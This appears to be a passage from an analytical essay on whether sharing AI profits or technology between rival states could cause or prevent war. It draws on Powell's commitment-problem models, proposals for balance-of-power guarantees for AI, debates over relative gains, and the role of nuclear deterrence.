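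Suppose the rival's chance of winning a war will rise from 30% to 50%, and the rival will win the later negotiations. If the rise happens in one period, the rival would have to pay the leader 2.4 times that period's total income to prevent a war. It doesn't have that much, and the leader wouldn't believe a promise to pay the rest later. If the shift takes ten periods, each rise is only 2 points, which is below the threshold. The rival can then keep the peace by leaving the leader 78% of the income in the first period. The leader's share falls to 60% by the tenth period and to 40% once the shift is over. The leader loses a great deal either way, but when the shift is slow, it would never do better by attacking.

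Powell showed that the same logic explains coups, civil wars and wars between states. Bargaining fails when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell's survey of this research, notes that outside money can help. If the rising rival could borrow enough to pay the leader at once, it would not have to rely on promises.

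Powell suspected that ordinary economic growth shifts power too slowly to cause wars this way. Suppose a rival with 30% of two countries' combined output grows 3% a year faster than the leader. If its chance of winning a war equals its share of output, that chance rises by only 0.6 percentage points in a year. If AI and robots doubled the rival's output in a year while the leader's stayed the same, the rival's chance would rise by 16 points. Growth that fast could make preventive war a much more serious possibility, although the leader could offset part of the shift by spending more on arms.

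The evidence for this theory is less developed than its mathematics. According to Powell's survey, the strongest statistical support comes from American state politics, where parties that expect to lose control are more likely to make their policies hard to reverse. That is weak evidence about countries with no court or constitution above them. Powell also cites a study of 30 randomly chosen civil wars, in which changes in foreign support often coincided with the end of the fighting. The study is consistent with the idea that shifts in power matter, but it doesn't test whether fear of a future shift starts wars.

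### A share the leader can refuse

The ministers' deal differs from a rival's own growth because the leader chooses what to pay. If $200 billion a year would make the rival strong too quickly, the leader can offer $100 billion, spread the money over more years, or pay in a form that converts slowly into military power. A leader that can do this has little reason to start a war over its own payments.

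The payment in the example would probably cause only a small shift in power. For a rival the size of China, it would probably add $20 billion to $40 billion a year to a military budget of $314 billion. If the leader spends $1 trillion on its forces and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their combined spending, the rival's chance would rise from about 24% to between 25% and 26%. From that starting point, it would have to rise by 3.8 points to cause a war, even assuming the rival wins every later negotiation. The gap would narrow over the years as the rival accumulated weapons, but slowly enough for the leader to respond. This conclusion doesn't hold for a payment that buys a sudden breakthrough, or for a small rival whose income the payment would multiply.

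The leader also has to consider what the rival would do without a deal. In the example, the leader pays the rival in return for a promise to stop racing. If the rival's AI programme would have raised the rival's chance by 20 points in two years, a payment that raises it by 2 points prevents most of that shift. Refusing to pay would save the leader $200 billion a year but might leave it facing a much stronger opponent.

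A leader is less free to refuse to share when its rival is dissatisfied enough to fight. In Powell's simple case, the rival with 10% of the income would fight unless it got 24%. The leader may then have to choose between a payment that strengthens the rival and a war now.

### Sharing to keep rivals level

The country that leads in AI may itself cause the dangerous shift. Suppose the leader's next generation of AI will raise its chance of winning from 70% to 90%. The rival is now the declining state, and by the same condition (9Δ > 0.7 + 0.1) it would rather fight now if the leader's chance is about to rise by more than about 9 points. The 20-point rise is well above that. If the leader shared enough of the new technology to limit its own gain to 5 points, the rival would no longer have this reason to attack.

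This case is the strongest argument for sharing AI that converts into power, because power-sharing prevents a war that benefit-sharing would not. Money for hospitals would not ease the rival's fear of falling 20 points behind.

In April 2025, Aarne and Petrie listed several "balance of power guarantees", arrangements meant to stop any major state from getting too far ahead in AI. Some would rely on chips that can prove how their owners use them.

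| What the states would agree | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| To limit the size of models or the computing power used to train them | Better methods get more out of the same inputs |
| To limit the total computing power in data centres | Better methods still raise what each chip can do |
| To limit what models can do in tests | Reliable tests are hard to build, and a state with more chips can run more copies |
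| To give each other access to leading models | Chips can't easily enforce this without a trusted third party |
| To let each side veto the other's new training runs | It is hard to aim the veto at only the risky ones |
| To build all leading AI in one joint project | It asks a great deal politically, and states must check for secret rivals to the project |
| To keep armed forces at about their present size | AI may add power through hacking or strategy, without new weapons |

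States could combine these. A country could give others access to its leading model at a market price, so it would not have to give up the income. Aarne and Petrie don't expect states to use a veto often. They think it would mainly give a lagging country some leverage when asking the leader to slow down or share.

The guarantees are all difficult because they require the leader to give up an advantage it could otherwise keep. The states also have to decide which balance of power to preserve, and a rising country may not want to freeze today's. Even equal access to AI wouldn't fully equalise power, since one country may have more factories to build what AI designs.

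A leader might prefer to offer what Aarne and Petrie call a sovereignty guarantee. It would keep its lead but promise not to build anything that threatened other countries' nuclear deterrents, or not to deploy powerful new offensive weapons. One precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences. The United States withdrew from it in 2002, after giving the required six months' notice. The rival would also have to worry about inventions that neither side foresaw when signing. By the time one appeared, the rival might be too far behind to object. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect countries that are behind to press for a balance of power while they still have leverage.

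### Paying a poorer rival to keep the peace

Several economists have found that a rich country can prevent a war by giving money to a poor one, even if neither can make a binding promise. Beviá and Corchón (2010), in *Peace agreements without commitment*, found that this works in many cases but fails when the gap in wealth is very large or war costs little. If the rich country is good enough at fighting, the poor country pays the rich one to keep the peace.

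Converting a share into military power changes how much a rich country must give a poor one to keep the peace. In a simple example, the rich country has 90 units of wealth and the poor one has 10. The poor country would win a war 25% of the time, and the winner would take the 80 units that survived. War is therefore worth 20 to the poor country, so a gift of slightly more than 10 is enough to make it prefer peace.

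Now suppose that each unit of the gift also raises the poor country's chance of winning. If each unit adds a tenth of a percentage point, the rich country has to give about 10.9 to keep the peace. If each unit adds a full point, the gift needed rises to 50. That would leave the rich country with 40, and it would refuse because it could expect 60 from fighting at once. A small transfer can therefore keep the peace when conversion is slow, but when conversion is fast, the transfer needed may be more than the rich country is willing to give.

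Garfinkel and Syropoulos reached a similar conclusion in their model of countries that choose between war and unarmed peace. Transfers improved the chances of peace, but war remained the only stable outcome for some initial divisions of wealth.

A payment may also fail to prevent war because the people who decide on war don't bear a fair share of its costs. In *Political Bias and War* (Jackson and Morelli, 2006), a leader is politically biased if his personal ratio of possible gains to risks from war differs from his country's. Some payment will always prevent war if neither side's leader is biased and both can enforce a treaty, but there may be no such payment if a leader is biased.

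Powell describes how this could happen inside a government. Suppose a ruling faction gets 90% of the state's income while in power and 10% after losing power. The faction has a 50% chance of keeping power in peacetime and a 90% chance after winning a war. Its state would win a war half the time, and war would destroy a fifth of the disputed wealth. The faction will accept peace only if its state gets at least 66% of that wealth, but the other state will offer at most 60%. If both states were united, they could agree on any split that gave each between 40% and 60%.

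A payment large enough to satisfy the rival's people may not satisfy its rulers. The AI leader could pay the rulers more, but the money might then help them stay in power without their people's consent.

### When a rival's gain matters more than one's own

Political scientists argued in the 1980s and 1990s about whether states refuse profitable deals because a rival would profit more. Joseph Grieco, a realist, thought they often do. He wrote a state's payoff from a deal as:

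U = V − k(W − V)

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose the rival's promise to stop racing is worth $300 billion a year to the leader, and the leader pays the rival $200 billion for it. The leader gains V = $100 billion. If giving up its programme costs the rival $50 billion, the rival gains W = $150 billion, which is $50 billion more than the leader. The leader accepts if k is below 2 and refuses if it is higher, because at k = 2 the $50 billion gap counts as a $100 billion loss and cancels out the leader's gain.

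Grieco tested his argument on trade codes that the United States and the European Community agreed on in 1979. He concluded that the Europeans held back in some areas because they feared American firms would gain more. But governments also hold back to protect their own firms from competition, and the two motives are hard to tell apart.

Duncan Snidal replied in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are many states. A leading state that refuses a deal with one rival may fall behind others that accept similar deals. His argument is less reassuring if only two countries can build the most advanced AI, because he expected relative gains to matter most in a contest between two states.

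Also in 1991, Powell questioned where k comes from. He assumed that states care only about their own gains and asked when they would still act as if a rival's gains hurt them. In his model, this happens when the rival could use its extra gain in a later attack that would be worth the losses. If the losses would rule out war, a state has no reason to refuse a profitable deal just because its partner profits more.

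Powell's explanation is more useful to the defence minister than Grieco's formula because it explains why k would differ between deals. An extra dollar for the rival should worry the leader a lot if the rival can soon turn it into a usable weapon, and hardly at all if it can't. The same government could sensibly accept an unequal split of the profits from a new medicine and refuse an equal exchange of hacking tools.

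### What nuclear weapons change

Nuclear weapons make war between the greatest powers extremely destructive. In the earlier example, a 70% chance of winning is worth 7 periods' income to the leader. If war would do the leader more damage than that, it would lose by fighting even before the rival grew stronger, so no shift in power could make a preventive war worthwhile. The rival can't gain by attacking the leader either. Each can then let the other grow richer with much less fear.

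Fearon adds that if nuclear weapons favour the defender, as many scholars believe, they also make the chance of winning less sensitive to income. In that case, demands lead to a stable division.

In 1953, before the Soviet Union had a large nuclear force, President Eisenhower worried in a letter that Powell quotes that the cost of deterring the Soviets forever might push the United States into war or dictatorship. He wondered whether the country had a duty to start the war at the best moment. The United States didn't start one, and the two sides lived with each other's arsenals for the rest of the Cold War. That is encouraging, but they came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, so they may have avoided it partly by luck.

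Whether this protection lasts depends on whether AI can find submarines, hide an attack or stop missiles. In an essay in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that AI won't end nuclear powers' vulnerability to each other. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) that he expects countermeasures that even superintelligent AI would struggle to beat. They are less confident, and add that a mistaken fear of a disarming first strike could still make governments quick to attack in a crisis.

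In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that superintelligent AI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if it brought an extremely rapid leap in military ability and defeated nuclear deterrence. If the improvement is gradual, they expect other states to build their own systems and stay roughly level. In Fearon's terms, the leap would be a jump in p(x), and the loss of the deterrent would bring the cost of war back down. A country that expected both changes at once would have the strongest reason to attack first.

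Researchers disagree about whether a nuclear power would attack another's AI programme. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed that states could deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage such attempts. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND researcher, argues that this threat is not credible because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, and neither would have a clear sign of when to strike. Delaney, in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, nevertheless sees a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, mainly because of commitment problems.

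Rendall and colleagues note that politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and that it is hard to imagine a leader starting a nuclear war over a rival's outwardly harmless research. But they add that a government that could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself might take the risk, as the United States did over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Katzke and Futerman point out that an attacker might hope to keep a strike on data centres limited, especially if it used cyberattacks or conventional weapons.

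The doubts about preventive war seem stronger when one nuclear power pays another $200 billion a year. The money arrives gradually, the leader can reduce it, and neither country could expect to survive a full-scale war in good shape. Handing over technology that might expose the other side's submarines would be far more dangerous, even if it were worth much less money.

Nuclear deterrence also does little to prevent the theft of designs or pressure on a small neighbour. The leader would have to respond to those with a smaller penalty, such as a cut in the next payment. Fearon worries less about AI disarming a great power than about it spreading weapons of mass destruction to many more actors and helping outsiders turn a society against itself.
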